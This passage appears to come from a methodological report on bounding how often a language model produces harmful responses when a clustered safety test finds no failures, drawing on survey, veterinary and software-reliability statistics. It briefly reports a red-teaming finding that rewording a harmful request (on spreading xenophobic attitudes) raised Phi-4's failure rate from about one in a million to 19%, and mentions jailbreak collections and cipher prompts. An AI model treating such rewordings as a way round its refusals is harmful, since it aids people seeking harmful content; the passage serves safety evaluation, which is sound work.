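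A tester should therefore draw thousands of samples to measure how often a model fails on one particular prompt, for example because attackers are already using it. Angell and colleagues also offer a method that needs fewer samples, which estimated failure probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. But neither approach shows how the model would respond to a prompt that the tester didn't try.

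### The same request in other words

Angell and colleagues give the clearest evidence of how much testing a single prompt can miss. They had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective as attacks, and estimated the failure probability of every version. Rewording a request often changed its failure probability by several orders of magnitude. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Phi-4's estimated failure probability on the original wording was about one in a million, but it failed 19% of the time on a version that asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread".

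Someone who sampled Phi-4 10,000 times with the original prompt would have had only about a 1% chance of seeing at least one harmful response, while a single sample with the reworded version had a 19% chance of being harmful. This is the most harmful of the 25 rewordings, so the typical difference is smaller. Still, no amount of sampling with the original would have shown how much worse the reworded version was.

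To estimate the risk from unseen prompts, Angell and colleagues randomly divided the 7,725 reworded requests into two groups. They used the failure probabilities in the first group, 30% of the total, to predict the highest failure probabilities in the second, and the predictions were fairly accurate. But if they divided the rewordings individually, as their description suggests, almost every one in the second group had another version of the same request in the first. In that case, the result supports predictions about new wordings of the same 309 requests. Testing predictions about new requests would require keeping all versions of each request in the same group.

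Davidov and colleagues face a similar limit when they train a model to predict, from the text of a new prompt, a number of samples that will probably all be safe. Their guarantee allows successive responses to one prompt to depend on each other in any way, but it requires the prompts to be independent draws from the population. It also includes an error allowance that shrinks as the number of calibration prompts grows. With 200 calibration prompts and 95% confidence, the allowance is at least 32 percentage points, however many responses the tester draws from each prompt.

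## The upper bound when clustered tests show no failure

The design effect multiplies the estimated variance, so it changes nothing when a test has no failures and that variance is zero. To get an upper bound in the running example, the developer must instead recalculate the probability of seeing no failures, accounting for the fact that responses come in families. Each of the 20 templates is a family of 50 responses, and the claim is about new templates from the same source.

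### The exact probability of a clean test

Let π now stand for the failure rate of a whole family, averaged over its wordings and the model's random choices. It differs from template to template, and its average over the population of templates is p. Suppose for the moment that the m responses to a template are independent once π is fixed. They are then all clean with probability (1 − π)^m. The tester draws the template at random, so the chance that it produces m clean responses is the average of this quantity over the population, E[(1 − π)^m]. For G templates drawn independently,

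P(no failures) = (E[(1 − π)^m])^G.

The ordinary formula gives (1 − p)^(Gm) instead. Jensen's inequality, used earlier for repeated samples of one prompt, applies to templates as well, because a curve that bends upward never falls below its tangents. Taking the tangent at p,

(1 − π)^m ≥ (1 − p)^m − m(1 − p)^(m−1) × (π − p).

The average of π − p over all templates is zero, so averaging both sides gives E[(1 − π)^m] ≥ (1 − p)^m. Raising both sides to the power G gives

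P(no failures) ≥ (1 − p)^(Gm).

For any given overall failure rate, a test is therefore at least as likely to show no failures as the ordinary formula implies, and more likely if the failure rate varies between templates.

At the 95% upper bound, all 20 templates are clean with probability 5%, so each one is clean with probability 0.05^(1/20), or 86.1%. The developer needs the highest p for which E[(1 − π)^50] can equal 0.861. If every template fails equally often, this is 0.30%. If failure rates differ between templates, it depends on how π varies.

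### Counting each template once

The 13.9% bound, which counts each template as one trial, needs no information about that variation. Because 1 − π is at most 1, (1 − π)^m ≤ 1 − π. Averaging over templates gives E[(1 − π)^m] ≤ 1 − p, and therefore

P(no failures) ≤ (1 − p)^G.

For 20 templates, the right side is below 5% when p is above 13.9%. The bound holds for any dependence among responses to the same template, as long as the templates are independent.

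Without further assumptions, no upper bound smaller than this one is safe, because each template might always fail or never fail. But the bound would be the same if the developer had collected 20 responses instead of 1,000. The other 980 can lower it only if the developer assumes something about how π varies.

### The beta-binomial bound

The usual assumption is that π follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. Here those numbers are p and ρ. The count of failures in a family then follows what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution. Saha, Miller and Wang (2015), in *A Comparison of Some Approximate Confidence Intervals for a Single Proportion*, give its formula for any number of failures. For zero failures it reduces to a product with one factor for each response:

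E[(1 − π)^m] = product over j = 0, 1, …, m − 1 of [1 − p(1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + jρ)].

The factor for j is the chance that the next response is clean after j clean ones from the same template. If p is 1% and ρ is 0.1, the first response to a template fails with probability 1%. After 49 clean responses, the fiftieth fails with probability 0.01 × 0.9/(0.9 + 4.9), or 0.16%, because a template with that record is probably one of the safer ones. Later responses therefore add much less evidence than the first few.

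Setting the product equal to 0.861 and solving for p by computer gives an upper bound of 0.86% if ρ is 0.1 and 3.3% if ρ is 0.5.

A shortcut gives almost the same figures by hand: p ≈ 3/(G × S), where S is the sum of the m terms (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + jρ). This is the rule of three with S trials for each template. With ρ = 0.5, the terms are 1, 1/2, 1/3, down to 1/50, which add up to 4.5. The 20 templates therefore count as 90 trials, and the bound is 3/90, or 3.3%. With ρ = 0.1, the sum is 17.4, so the templates count as 347 trials and the bound is 0.86%.

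A ρ of 0.5 is plausible. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that do office tasks in simulated workspaces, found a correlation of 0.48 between trials of the same task in a pilot run. It computes its margins of error by bootstrap, redrawing whole tasks 10,000 times. This is a sensible way to account for clustering when some trials are unsafe, but it can't give a useful upper bound when none are, because every redraw then also has no unsafe trials and the interval runs from zero to zero.

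The figures of 0.86% and 3.3% also assume that the 50 responses to a template are independent once its failure rate is fixed. In the running example they probably aren't, because the five samples of each wording form a smaller cluster inside the family. A cautious tester can keep one response to each wording. If all 1,000 responses are clean, so are the 200 kept, and the formula applies with m = 10 and ρ as the correlation between different wordings of a template. With ρ = 0.1, the bound rises from 0.86% to 2.1%.

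### Putting the effective sample size into the ordinary formula

Many people would instead replace n with the effective sample size, n_eff, in the ordinary formula, which is quicker and gives a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n_eff). In the running example, n_eff is 169 if ρ is 0.1 and 39 if ρ is 0.5, so the bounds are 1.75% and 7.4%. Both are about twice the beta-binomial figures for the same ρ.

The gap arises because n_eff reflects only the variance, while the beta-binomial bound uses the whole distribution. In a beta distribution with ρ = 0.1, many templates have a failure rate that is low but well above zero. These templates contribute little to the variance, but with 50 responses to each, the tester has a good chance of seeing at least one failure among them.

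The beta-binomial bound is lower because it assumes that some templates are mildly unsafe. If there are no such templates, the bound is too low.

### Why ρ does not fix the bound

Suppose that a few bad templates fail half of the time and the rest never fail. A bad template would produce 50 clean responses less than once in a trillion tries, so the test is clean only if it contains no bad template. The share of bad templates in the population can be as high as 13.9%, and the failure rate as high as 7.0%. ρ is then 0.46, for which the beta-binomial bound is 3.0%, less than half of the correct 7.0%.

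If the true failure rate is 1%, a test of 1,000 independent responses has a 0.004% probability of showing no failures. If failure rates across templates follow a beta distribution with a ρ of 0.5, the probability is 41%. If 2% of the templates fail half of the time and the others never fail, which makes ρ about 0.49, the probability is 67%. A developer who saw no failures and assumed independence would feel certain that the rate was below 1%, even though in the last case about two-thirds of tests would show no failures at a rate of exactly 1%.

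For fixed p and ρ, a clean test is most likely if some templates never fail and all the others fail at the same rate, c = p + ρ(1 − p). To prove this, we can compare the curve (1 − π)^m with the parabola that meets it at π = 0 and is tangent to it at π = c. At any π, the curve minus the parabola equals π(π − c)²/6 times the curve's third derivative at some point between 0 and 1. That derivative is never positive there, so the curve never rises above the parabola. The parabola's average depends only on the mean and variance of π, which p and ρ determine. This average is therefore an upper bound on E[(1 − π)^m] for every population with the same p and ρ. The population with only the rates 0 and c reaches the bound, because the curve and the parabola meet at both rates.

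A share p/c of the templates is bad in this worst case, so the bound is the value of p that solves

1 − (p/c) × [1 − (1 − c)^m] = 0.05^(1/G).

The table compares all the methods for 20 templates with 50 clean responses each.

| How the tester gets the bound | Assumption about the templates | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every response | All fail equally often | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% |
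| Beta-binomial | Failure rates follow a beta distribution | 0.37% | 0.86% | 3.3% | 9.8% |
| n_eff in the ordinary formula | None stated | 0.45% | 1.75% | 7.4% | 12.6% |
| Worst case for this ρ | Only the value of ρ | 0.38% | 1.6% | 7.5% | 12.7% |
| Count every template | None | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The bounds from n_eff stay close to the worst case, partly because the two calculations give nearly the same probability of a clean test when p is small and each template has many responses. Under these conditions, n_eff is about G/ρ. In the worst case, a share of roughly p/ρ of the templates is bad, and a test is clean only if all G draws miss them. The match gets worse with fewer templates. For five templates of 50 responses each and a ρ of 0.5, n_eff gives a bound of 26%, and the worst case is 29%.

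Collecting more responses per template widens the gap between the methods further. Suppose ρ is 0.1 and the tester collects 5,000 clean responses to each of the same 20 templates. The beta-binomial bound falls from 0.86% to 0.26%, and would keep falling towards zero with more responses, while the worst-case bound stays at 1.6%. The beta distribution gives every template some chance of failure, however small, so more clean responses always lower the bound. But if many templates are perfectly safe, even 5,000 responses to each of them add no information about the templates the tester didn't write. A clean test can't distinguish between these two populations, so the very low beta-binomial figures are hard to trust.

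### The dispute over exact intervals

Survey statisticians faced the zero-count problem long before anyone tested language models, because household surveys often look for rare conditions in clustered samples. Graubard and Korn (1998) reported in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* that analysts of such surveys were using intervals based on the normal distribution even when very few people tested positive. Graubard and Korn proposed a simple modification of the exact binomial interval and applied it to the prevalence of HIV and of cocaine use. In limited simulations, the modified interval contained the true proportion more reliably than the normal interval and two other alternatives.

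Their method essentially replaces n with n_eff, and it has become routine. *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure*, the manual for part of the widely used statistics program SAS, describes it for several kinds of interval. The program also shrinks n_eff a little to allow for a small number of clusters, using a ratio of two values from Student's t distribution. With 20 templates, this adjustment removes about 12% of n_eff and would raise the 1.75% bound to 2.0%.

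In August 2017 the US National Center for Health Statistics made the interval part of its test of whether a proportion is reliable enough to publish. *kg nchs* (Ward, 2019) describes software that applies the agency's rules. The software calculates n_eff as p̂(1 − p̂) divided by the estimated variance. When there are no positive cases, as in the running example, this is zero divided by zero, so the software sets n_eff equal to n. That removes the correction for clustering, which the example needs.

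Ward illustrates this with a 2014 survey of visits to doctors' offices. None of the 376 visits by Hispanic men aged 18 to 44 involved a patient with congestive heart failure. The software gives a two-sided upper limit of 0.98%, the same as for 376 independent visits. In the same survey, 440 visits by Hispanic women aged 65 or over had an effective sample size of only 119. If clustering and weighting reduced the men's effective sample size by the same proportion, their limit would be about 3.6%. The agency's rules require a statistician to review any zero proportion with a narrow interval. A developer who ran the software on the 1,000 clean responses would get 0.37%, the two-sided bound for independent trials, and might have no such reviewer.

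Kaur objects to using n_eff in an exact interval because it is usually not a whole number. Instead, Kaur asks developers for an exact interval based on the actual number of trials and a second interval that models the clustering directly, using either the beta-binomial distribution or generalized estimating equations (GEE).

Kaur's objection that n_eff can be a fraction is weak when the failure count is zero. The expression (1 − p)^n is defined for any positive n, and Franco and colleagues use fractional sample sizes in their intervals throughout. Kaur is right that n_eff describes only a variance, but both suggested replacements handle a result with no failures even worse.

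GEE estimates the variance from the differences between clusters, without assuming a distribution for them. If every cluster has zero failures, there are no differences, so the interval has no width. Saha and colleagues avoid this by adding made-up observations to the data. One version adds half a failure and half a non-failure, and another adds two of each. Even if these additions also raise the centre of the interval, the upper bound in the running example is about 0.07% with the first version and 0.27% with the second. Both are lower than the 0.30% for independent responses, so this correction for clustering makes the model look safer than no correction would.

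The beta-binomial gives a sensible bound once the tester supplies ρ, but it can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures. Whatever the failure rate, that result is most probable when ρ is 1, so a fit that leaves ρ free treats each template as either always failing or never failing.

Saha and colleagues also used simulations to compare 15 intervals over 180 combinations of failure rate, correlation and cluster sizes, with 10,000 simulated data sets for each. The exact interval with n_eff was cautious, with typical coverage above 96% for a nominal 95%. Coverage of the GEE interval that adds half a failure fell below 94%. They also report that an earlier interval based on the beta-binomial distribution seriously undercovers when there are few clusters. This evidence favours the survey statisticians, but only mildly, because the simulations covered a limited range of cases. The lowest failure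 rate was 5%, well above what a developer hopes to show. All the data came from beta-binomial distributions, and the simulations included no populations in which most templates are perfectly safe.

If a safety claim has to rest on a single value of ρ and families of equal size, n_eff in the ordinary formula is probably the better default, since it gives a bound close to the worst case, while the beta-binomial bound can be less than half the worst-case bound. With unequal families, the n_eff bound can be far too high. In the earlier test with 525 responses to one template and 25 to each of the other 19, a ρ of 0.1 gives an effective sample size of 34 and a bound of 8.5%. The exact formula, applied to each template with its own number of responses, gives 1.1% under the beta-binomial and 1.7% in the worst case. The extra 500 clean responses can't make the evidence weaker, but they lower n_eff.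 A tester with unequal families can avoid this problem by solving the worst-case equation directly, with one factor for each template.

### When a few failures would be better news

Engineers who certify critical software also run long tests in the hope of seeing no failures, so that they can bound the probability that the system fails when called upon. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes the usual argument for independence, which is that calls on the system are rare and its state resets between them. It adds that even slight correlation between failures could produce dangerously optimistic claims in the worst case. Opening a new conversation for each response resets a language model in much the same way, but 50 of the prompts still share a template.

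A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), gives a method for assessors to state some doubt about independence and calculate the lowest confidence in a failure bound consistent with their beliefs. Counterintuitively, this confidence can be lower when a system shows no failures than when the same system shows some.

An invented example with the 1,000 responses shows how this can happen. Suppose the tester considers only two possibilities, equally likely before the test. In the first, the model fails 0.2% of the time and the responses are independent. In the second, 5% of templates always fail and the rest never do. The probability of seeing no failures is 13.5% in the first case and 36% in the second, so after a clean test the probability of the first, safer case is only 27%. If exactly one of the 1,000 responses fails, the tester can be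 sure of the first case, because a bad template would have produced 50 failures.

The single failure is reassuring because it shows that responses to a template can differ. A test with no failures doesn't show this, and it makes strong correlation somewhat more plausible. The effect depends heavily on the assessor's prior beliefs, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* also finds cases in which assuming independence does little or no harm.

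### Proving that a herd is free from disease

Veterinary disease surveys are perhaps the closest match to a safety test that finds no failures. A country that exports livestock may have to show that a disease is absent, or nearly so, using a sample in which every animal tests negative. The *Terrestrial Animal Health Code* of the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) states that infection usually clusters, and that both the design and the analysis of a survey should account for this.

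Vets usually sample herds first and then animals within each herd. Kopacka's *FFD*, a guide to software from the Austrian Agency for Health and Food Safety, sets out the calculation, which follows Cameron and Baldock (1998). Instead of using ρ, the vet chooses two "design prevalences": the share f of herds that would be infected if the disease were present, and the share c of animals that would be infected within an infected herd.

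The chance that a survey finds the disease in an infected herd is called the herd sensitivity. If the vet tests m animals in a large herd, and the test detects a share s of infected animals, it is

h = 1 − (1 − cs)^m.

A randomly drawn herd gives a positive result with probability fh, so G herds all test negative with probability (1 − fh)^G. The vet picks G to make this 5%. In Kopacka's example, a country with 15,000 herds must rule out infection in 0.2% or more of them. Infected herds have 20% of their animals infected, the test detects 90% of cases, and the vet wants a herd sensitivity of at least 70%. Testing seven animals achieves this in any herd of 32 or more, but the vet has to visit 2,036 herds. The guide's formulas also account for the finite number of animals and herds, which slightly lowers the number that must be tested.

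The same calculation works for templates. A template counts as bad if it fails at least a share c of the time. With 50 responses to each of 20 templates and a perfect grader, a test with no failures gives the following 95% upper bounds.

| Failure rate c of a bad template | Chance that 50 responses expose it | Share of templates that could be bad | Overall failure rate, if the other templates never fail |
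|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 35% | 0.35% |
| 10% | 99.5% | 14.0% | 1.4% |
| 50% | almost 100% | 13.9% | 7.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The bounds on the share of bad templates hold regardless of how the other templates behave. The last column also assumes that every bad template fails at a rate of exactly c. Its values range from nearly the ordinary bound to the bound from counting templates, and only c changes between them.

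A developer may find c easier to argue about than ρ, because c is how often a template works if it gets past the model's refusals at all. Vets face the same choice, and Kopacka notes that they usually take the within-herd figure from expert opinion or surveys. Ausvet's online calculator, *Analysis of simple 2-stage freedom survey*, analyses surveys that recorded no positive results.

The veterinary calculations can also guide how a safety test divides its responses between more templates and more samples per template. *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* calculated that 62 herds with 9 animals from each, 558 animals in total, are needed to detect infection in 5% of herds when 30% of the animals in an infected herd carry the virus. A safety test with the same design, 62 templates and 9 responses to each, could rule out bad templates making up 5% of the population.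 The running example uses nearly twice as many responses but can't rule out 13%.

The term "freedom from disease" overstates what these surveys establish. *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring*, which covers atypical scrapie, a disease of sheep and goats, states that if a survey has a design prevalence of 10% and finds no cases, up to 10% of the population could still be infected.

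A large number of negative tests may be weak evidence about a group that was barely sampled, as a European survey of deer shows. Between 2007 and 2010, 21 EU countries and Norway tested more than 13,000 samples for chronic wasting disease and similar brain diseases. None was positive, and treating the samples as independent would give an upper bound of 0.023% on prevalence. But *Chronic wasting disease (CWD) in cervids* (Ricci, Allende and colleagues, 2017) reports that most of the samples came from red deer and white-tailed deer, and only 74 came from reindeer. For reindeer alone, the bound is 4.0% even if all 74 were independent. In 2016 Norway confirmed Europe's first case of chronic wasting disease, in a wild reindeer.

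The disease may have arrived after the survey ended. In 2010, the European Food Safety Authority had concluded only that there was no epidemic and that cases could exist in areas nobody had sampled. Ricci and colleagues recommended two-stage sampling for the next round of surveillance, drawing farms and geographical areas at random and testing high-risk animals within each.

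## Where the correlation comes from when nothing failed

Except for counting families, the methods that allow for clustering need a value of ρ or some other assumption about how failure rates vary. When a test has no failures, its 1,000 identical scores give the developer no information about either. Vets planning a herd survey take the within-herd prevalence from earlier surveys or from experts for the same reason, since it can't be estimated from a survey with no positive animals.

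### Zero divided by zero

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) groups texts by the person who wrote them and uses the standard definition of ρ, the variance between groups divided by the total variance. In a clean test, every response in every family scores zero, so both variances are zero and the estimate is 0/0.

The usual methods that avoid estimating ρ fail too, because the clustered standard error is zero and a bootstrap returns the interval [0, 0]. Bootstraps can also give poor intervals in much less extreme cases. In the simulations in *Variance estimation for effective coverage measures*, a study of health surveys, one version of the bootstrap gave intervals that missed the true value too often when samples were small or the underlying proportions were close to 0 or 1, and another did so consistently.

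When nothing failed, a program that prints a ρ of 0 instead of an error would make the result look like evidence of independence. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they combine small studies of a rare event. *Persistent left ventricular systolic dysfunction at ≥6 months after SARS-CoV-2–associated MIS-C* pooled ten groups of patients who had had an inflammatory illness after Covid, and seven of the groups had no cases of lasting heart weakness. A common measure of how much studies differ was 0%. The researchers did not take this as evidence that the groups were alike, because so few cases provide little information about differences.

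Franco and colleagues excluded simulated samples with zero estimated variance, so their results on coverage don't apply to samples without positives. Such samples can be common. In one of their settings, with 30 people in clusters of three, an expected proportion of 5% and a ρ of 0.25, the beta-binomial formula implies that roughly 30% of samples would contain no positives. Their advice on which interval to use is therefore of little help when a safety test finds no failures, which is the result testers most hope to report.

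### Borrowing ρ from a pilot

The obvious remedy is to estimate ρ from other data. Qiu tested this on the maths templates and software projects described earlier, estimating ρ from a pilot and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For maths, the pilot used templates made from 15 of the original questions, and the evaluation drew on the other 85. When the tests drew on few sources, the widened 95% intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time for maths and 94% to 95% for software.

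Qiu compared this with a bootstrap that redraws whole sources from the test itself. The bootstrap intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with 100 maths problems from ten templates, 53% with 40 software tasks from two projects, and 0% with 40 software tasks from one project. When there is only one project, every redraw returns the same 40 tasks, so the interval has no width, as in a clean test.

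Borrowing worked less well for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. The widened intervals had 85% coverage with 20 templates and 76% with ten. Qiu suspects that the pilot was too small to estimate ρ for such a score, and a pilot of 24 questions raised coverage to 88% and 82%. The widening factor may also leave out features of the sampling that matter more for this score. Safety testers use a similar score when they flag a prompt if any of several responses is harmful. A borrowed ρ is therefore probably less trustworthy for the share of flagged prompts than for the failure rate per response.

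The pilot also needs enough sources. With six questions in the pilot, the errors in Qiu's predictions of how much a ten-template test would vary ranged from −38% to +20%, excluding the most extreme tenth of the results. With 15 or 24 questions, the range was −12% to +16%. Qiu recommends several problems from each of at least 15 sources. The maths pilot took 2,560 model calls, compared with 1,600 for a single evaluation, so it is worthwhile only if the tester can reuse the result.

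Medical pilots are often smaller than this, with an average of eight clusters according to *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials*. If ρ is around 0.1, a pilot with ten clusters of about 50 people might show only that a proportion lies between 30% and 70%. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* recommends reporting ρ with its own confidence interval, and notes that estimates of ρ are often very imprecise when there are few clusters. For example, if the true ρ is 0.1 and scores are normally distributed, a standard approximation gives an estimate from 20 clusters of 50 a standard error of about 0.035, so the estimate could easily be 0.03 or 0.17. In the running example, the worst-case bound is 0.6% if ρ is 0.03 and 2.7% if it is 0.17.

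A safety tester also faces a difficulty that Qiu did not, because the pilot must contain failures. If a model fails 0.3% of the time, a pilot of 150 independent responses has a 64% chance of containing none, and correlation makes that outcome even more likely. The developer would then have two data sets without failures and could not estimate ρ from either.

So the failures usually have to come from another model, another set of prompts or another scoring rule. On the software tasks, results from three earlier systems predicted how much a typical new system's score would vary nearly as well as results from ten. But systems differed, and Qiu suggests that teams re-estimate ρ from their own results, which a developer whose test found no failures can't do.

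### Correlations from other populations

Trial planners often take ρ from published studies because they have no data of their own. Pagel, Prost and colleagues (2011), in *Intracluster correlation coefficients and coefficients of variation for perinatal outcomes*, point out that most published values for the health of mothers and newborns come from hospitals and may not hold in the community. *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance* gives a reason its values may be too high for other settings. Its data cover only women with potentially life-threatening conditions, among whom related problems are more common than among pregnant women in general, and ρ tends to rise with how common an outcome is.

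A collection of jailbreaks that worked on earlier models resembles the hospital data. Its compilers chose each prompt because it had made a model fail, so failures are common, and a ρ estimated from this collection may be a poor guide to the ρ of a test made of ordinary harmful requests.

Pagel and colleagues found values of ρ between 0 and 0.00051 for deaths of mothers in the five community trials they analysed, but they warn that estimates for such rare outcomes are unlikely to be reliable. The average cluster in one of these trials had 27,953 people, and at that size a ρ of 0.00051 gives a design effect of about 15. Even a correlation this small can therefore matter, and a developer who reads that ρ is "close to zero" needs to know the cluster size to judge whether it does.

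### A looser threshold, a graded score or a weaker model

A tester can often get some failures by lowering the threshold for what counts as one. Suppose the grader gives each response a harm score from 0 to 100, and the test counts 80 or more as a failure. The tester could count everything above 40 as a failure and estimate ρ from those results, or estimate ρ directly from the scores. Both methods use the same model and prompts, which removes two of the worries about borrowing ρ.

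They don't measure quite the right ρ, though. For yes-or-no outcomes, ρ depends on the failure rate, even if nothing about the templates changes. Suppose that harm scores follow a bell curve, that the scores of two responses to the same template have a correlation of 0.5, and that a response fails if its score is above a threshold. As the tester raises the threshold, failures become rarer and the correlation between the yes-or-no outcomes falls.

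| Failure rate at the threshold | ρ between yes-or-no outcomes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.12 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 |

A tester who used the threshold with a 10% failure rate would borrow a ρ of 0.25 and get a worst-case bound of 3.9% for the running example. If the strict failure rate is about 1%, the right ρ is 0.12 and the bound is 1.9%. Under this model, relaxing the rule makes the bound too high, which is the safer direction. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* found a related gap in British records of people with type 2 diabetes. For clinical events, the correlation was much larger on the underlying scale of a logistic model than on the scale of proportions, which is the scale the design effect uses.

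Survey statisticians have long dealt with thresholds by analyzing the yes-or-no outcome directly, an approach that *The Exceedance Design Effect* traces to work on medians and other quantiles in the 1950s and 1960s. The tester turns each score into a 1 or a 0 at the threshold and calculates the variance of those values. If no response crosses the threshold, ρ is again 0/0. The tester can still calculate ρ at several looser thresholds and see whether it rises or falls as they get stricter, but has to guess its value at the threshold that no response crosses.

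That guess can be badly wrong if severe failures have a different cause from mild ones. Suppose that every template draws a slightly too helpful answer 10% of the time, while 0.3% of templates produce a severe failure every time. Then ρ is only about 0.03 at the loose threshold, because nearly all the failures there are mild, but it is 1 at the strict threshold. A tester who used the loose value would report a worst-case bound of about 0.55%, when only the 13.9% from counting templates is safe. Real models are unlikely to be this extreme, but a jailbreak that works on almost every request is much closer to the severe failures in this example than to the mild ones.

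A weaker model will fail under the strict rule, so the tester doesn't have to relax it. The best substitute is probably an earlier version of the same model, from before its last round of safety training. It will fail more often than the finished model, so its ρ may be too high for the reason shown in the table. A less closely related model can give a ρ that is too high or too low. For example, Mistral-7B couldn't read the SORRY-Bench ciphers, so its results would suggest that all cipher templates are equally safe, but that wouldn't apply to a model that can read some of them.

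### How much correlation a claim can bear

The developer can report the bound for a range of values of ρ instead of defending one value. Across the range in the previous section's table, the worst-case bounds ran from 0.38% to 12.7%, so a reader may reasonably ask which end to believe.

The developer can also calculate how large the design effect would have to be to change a conclusion. *Lipid Indicators and Low Bone Mass Among Taiwanese Adults* used survey data that lacked the details needed to correct for the sampling design. For each finding, the researchers calculated a "critical design effect", the value at which the 95% interval would widen enough to include no association. They didn't have to assume a design effect, and readers could judge whether that value was plausible.

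For a clean test, the equivalent is the highest ρ at which the result still supports the claim. The table gives this value for the 20 templates with 50 clean responses each.

| Claimed upper bound | Highest ρ that supports it, worst case | Highest ρ that supports it, beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| 1% | 0.061 | 0.13 |
| 3% | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.91 |

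The running example would still support a claim of less than 1% if ρ were 0.034, the median for software projects in Qiu's data, but not if it were 0.48, the correlation between trials of one office task in *ClawsBench*. It would support a claim of less than 10% at either value. Neither correlation comes from a test like the running example, so this comparison doesn't establish whether the claim is true, but a critic can use it to see how large a correlation to look for.

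If nobody can justify a ρ below 1, the developer has to count families and report a bound of 13.9%. That bound still requires independent families and a record of which family each response belongs to.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian assessor can treat the correlation as another unknown and give it a prior probability distribution. If the test finds no failures, the data will do little to correct that prior, so an arbitrary distribution chosen for convenience could determine the result. Kizito Salako and Xingyu Zhao, in the two papers on software reliability mentioned earlier, avoid this with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, and the method finds the prior distribution that fits those beliefs and gives the lowest confidence in the system.

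To allow for correlation, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* uses a simple Markov model, in which each outcome depends only on the one before. The model has two parameters: the failure rate p and the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. To keep the overall failure rate at p, the probability of a failure after a clean response must be p(1 − λ)/(1 − p). The chance that all n responses are clean is therefore

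(1 − p) × [1 − p(1 − λ)/(1 − p)]^(n − 1).

If λ = p, the responses are independent and the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. If λ = 1, a run that starts clean stays clean, so the chance is 1 − p however long the test lasts, the same as for a single trial.

Here is how the method might work for a language model, with invented numbers. The assessor is 75% confident, before the test, that the failure rate is at most 0.01%, and wants to know how confident to be afterwards that it is at most 1%. The assessor also gives a 5% probability to positive correlation and none to negative correlation. The least favourable prior that fits these beliefs has three parts:

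- a 75% probability that the failure rate is exactly 0.01% and the responses are independent;
- a 20% probability that the rate is just above 1% and the responses are independent;
- a 5% probability that the rate is just above 1% and λ = 1.

Bayes' theorem then gives the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%.

| Clean responses | If the assessor is certain of independence | With a 5% doubt |
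|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 100 | 89% | 86% |
| 600 | 99.9% | 93.4% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 93.2% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 85% |
| 50,000 | almost 100% | 9% |

With the doubt included, confidence peaks at around 600 responses and then falls. The first few hundred clean responses nearly eliminate the second possibility. After that, more clean responses favour the third over the first. A model with a failure rate of 0.01% would fail about five times in 50,000 responses on average, and has only a 0.7% chance of not failing at all. If λ = 1 and the failure rate is 1%, the chance of no failures is 99%.

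The fall doesn't depend on these numbers. *The Unnecessity* proves that, for any continuous prior on the failure rate, the conservative confidence eventually goes to zero if the assessor gives any probability to positive correlation. Doubts about negative correlation have no noticeable effect, because a clean run makes negative correlation unlikely. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* gives an example with 100,000 clean tests and a prior that excludes perfect software. A 0.35% doubt about independence raises the upper bound on the failure rate, at 99% confidence, from 0.0047% to 10%.

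The exception is a system that might have no faults. A fault-free system would never fail, so clean tests also raise the probability that the system is fault-free. Suppose an assessor of a nuclear protection system is 70% confident that it is fault-free and gives 5% to positive correlation. The conservative confidence then rises towards 93% as clean tests accumulate, and never falls. If the assessor gives the entire remaining 30% to positive correlation, confidence stays at about 70% however many clean tests there are. *Demonstrating Software Reliability* doesn't extend this exception to self-driving cars, because they depend on imperfect machine learning. Developers of language models probably can't use it either, since a model has some small probability of producing any text.

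The third possibility is arguably unrealistic for a safety test, because the order of the responses is arbitrary and nothing links the responses to one template with those to the next. If instead all the responses to a template agree but the 20 templates are independent, a failure rate of 1% gives a clean test with probability 0.99^20, or 82%. Replacing the third possibility with this one raises the confidence after 1,000 responses only from 93.2% to 94.3%. If the 1,000 responses came from 250 templates, the confidence would be 99.4%.

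But some faults affect a whole test at once. *Demonstrating Software Reliability* suggests that the test cases may be too easy, or that the method for telling success from failure may miss some failures. A grader that doesn't recognise a certain kind of harm would pass every response that contains it, whether the prompts came from 20 templates or 250. The falling confidence is a reasonable reaction to this possibility, because a very long clean record may be due more to a flaw in the grader than to the safety of the model. More responses can't rule this out, so the assessor needs separate evidence, such as the grader's verdicts on responses already known to be harmful.

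### Families without labels

To count families or estimate ρ, the tester must know which prompts belong together. A test set gathered from the internet or from several suppliers may not include this information, so the tester has to reconstruct the families from the text of the prompts.

Near-duplicate detection groups prompts by their wording. A program cuts each prompt into short overlapping runs of words and groups two prompts if the share of runs they have in common is above a threshold. Embedding methods use a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so the program groups prompts whose embeddings are close enough.

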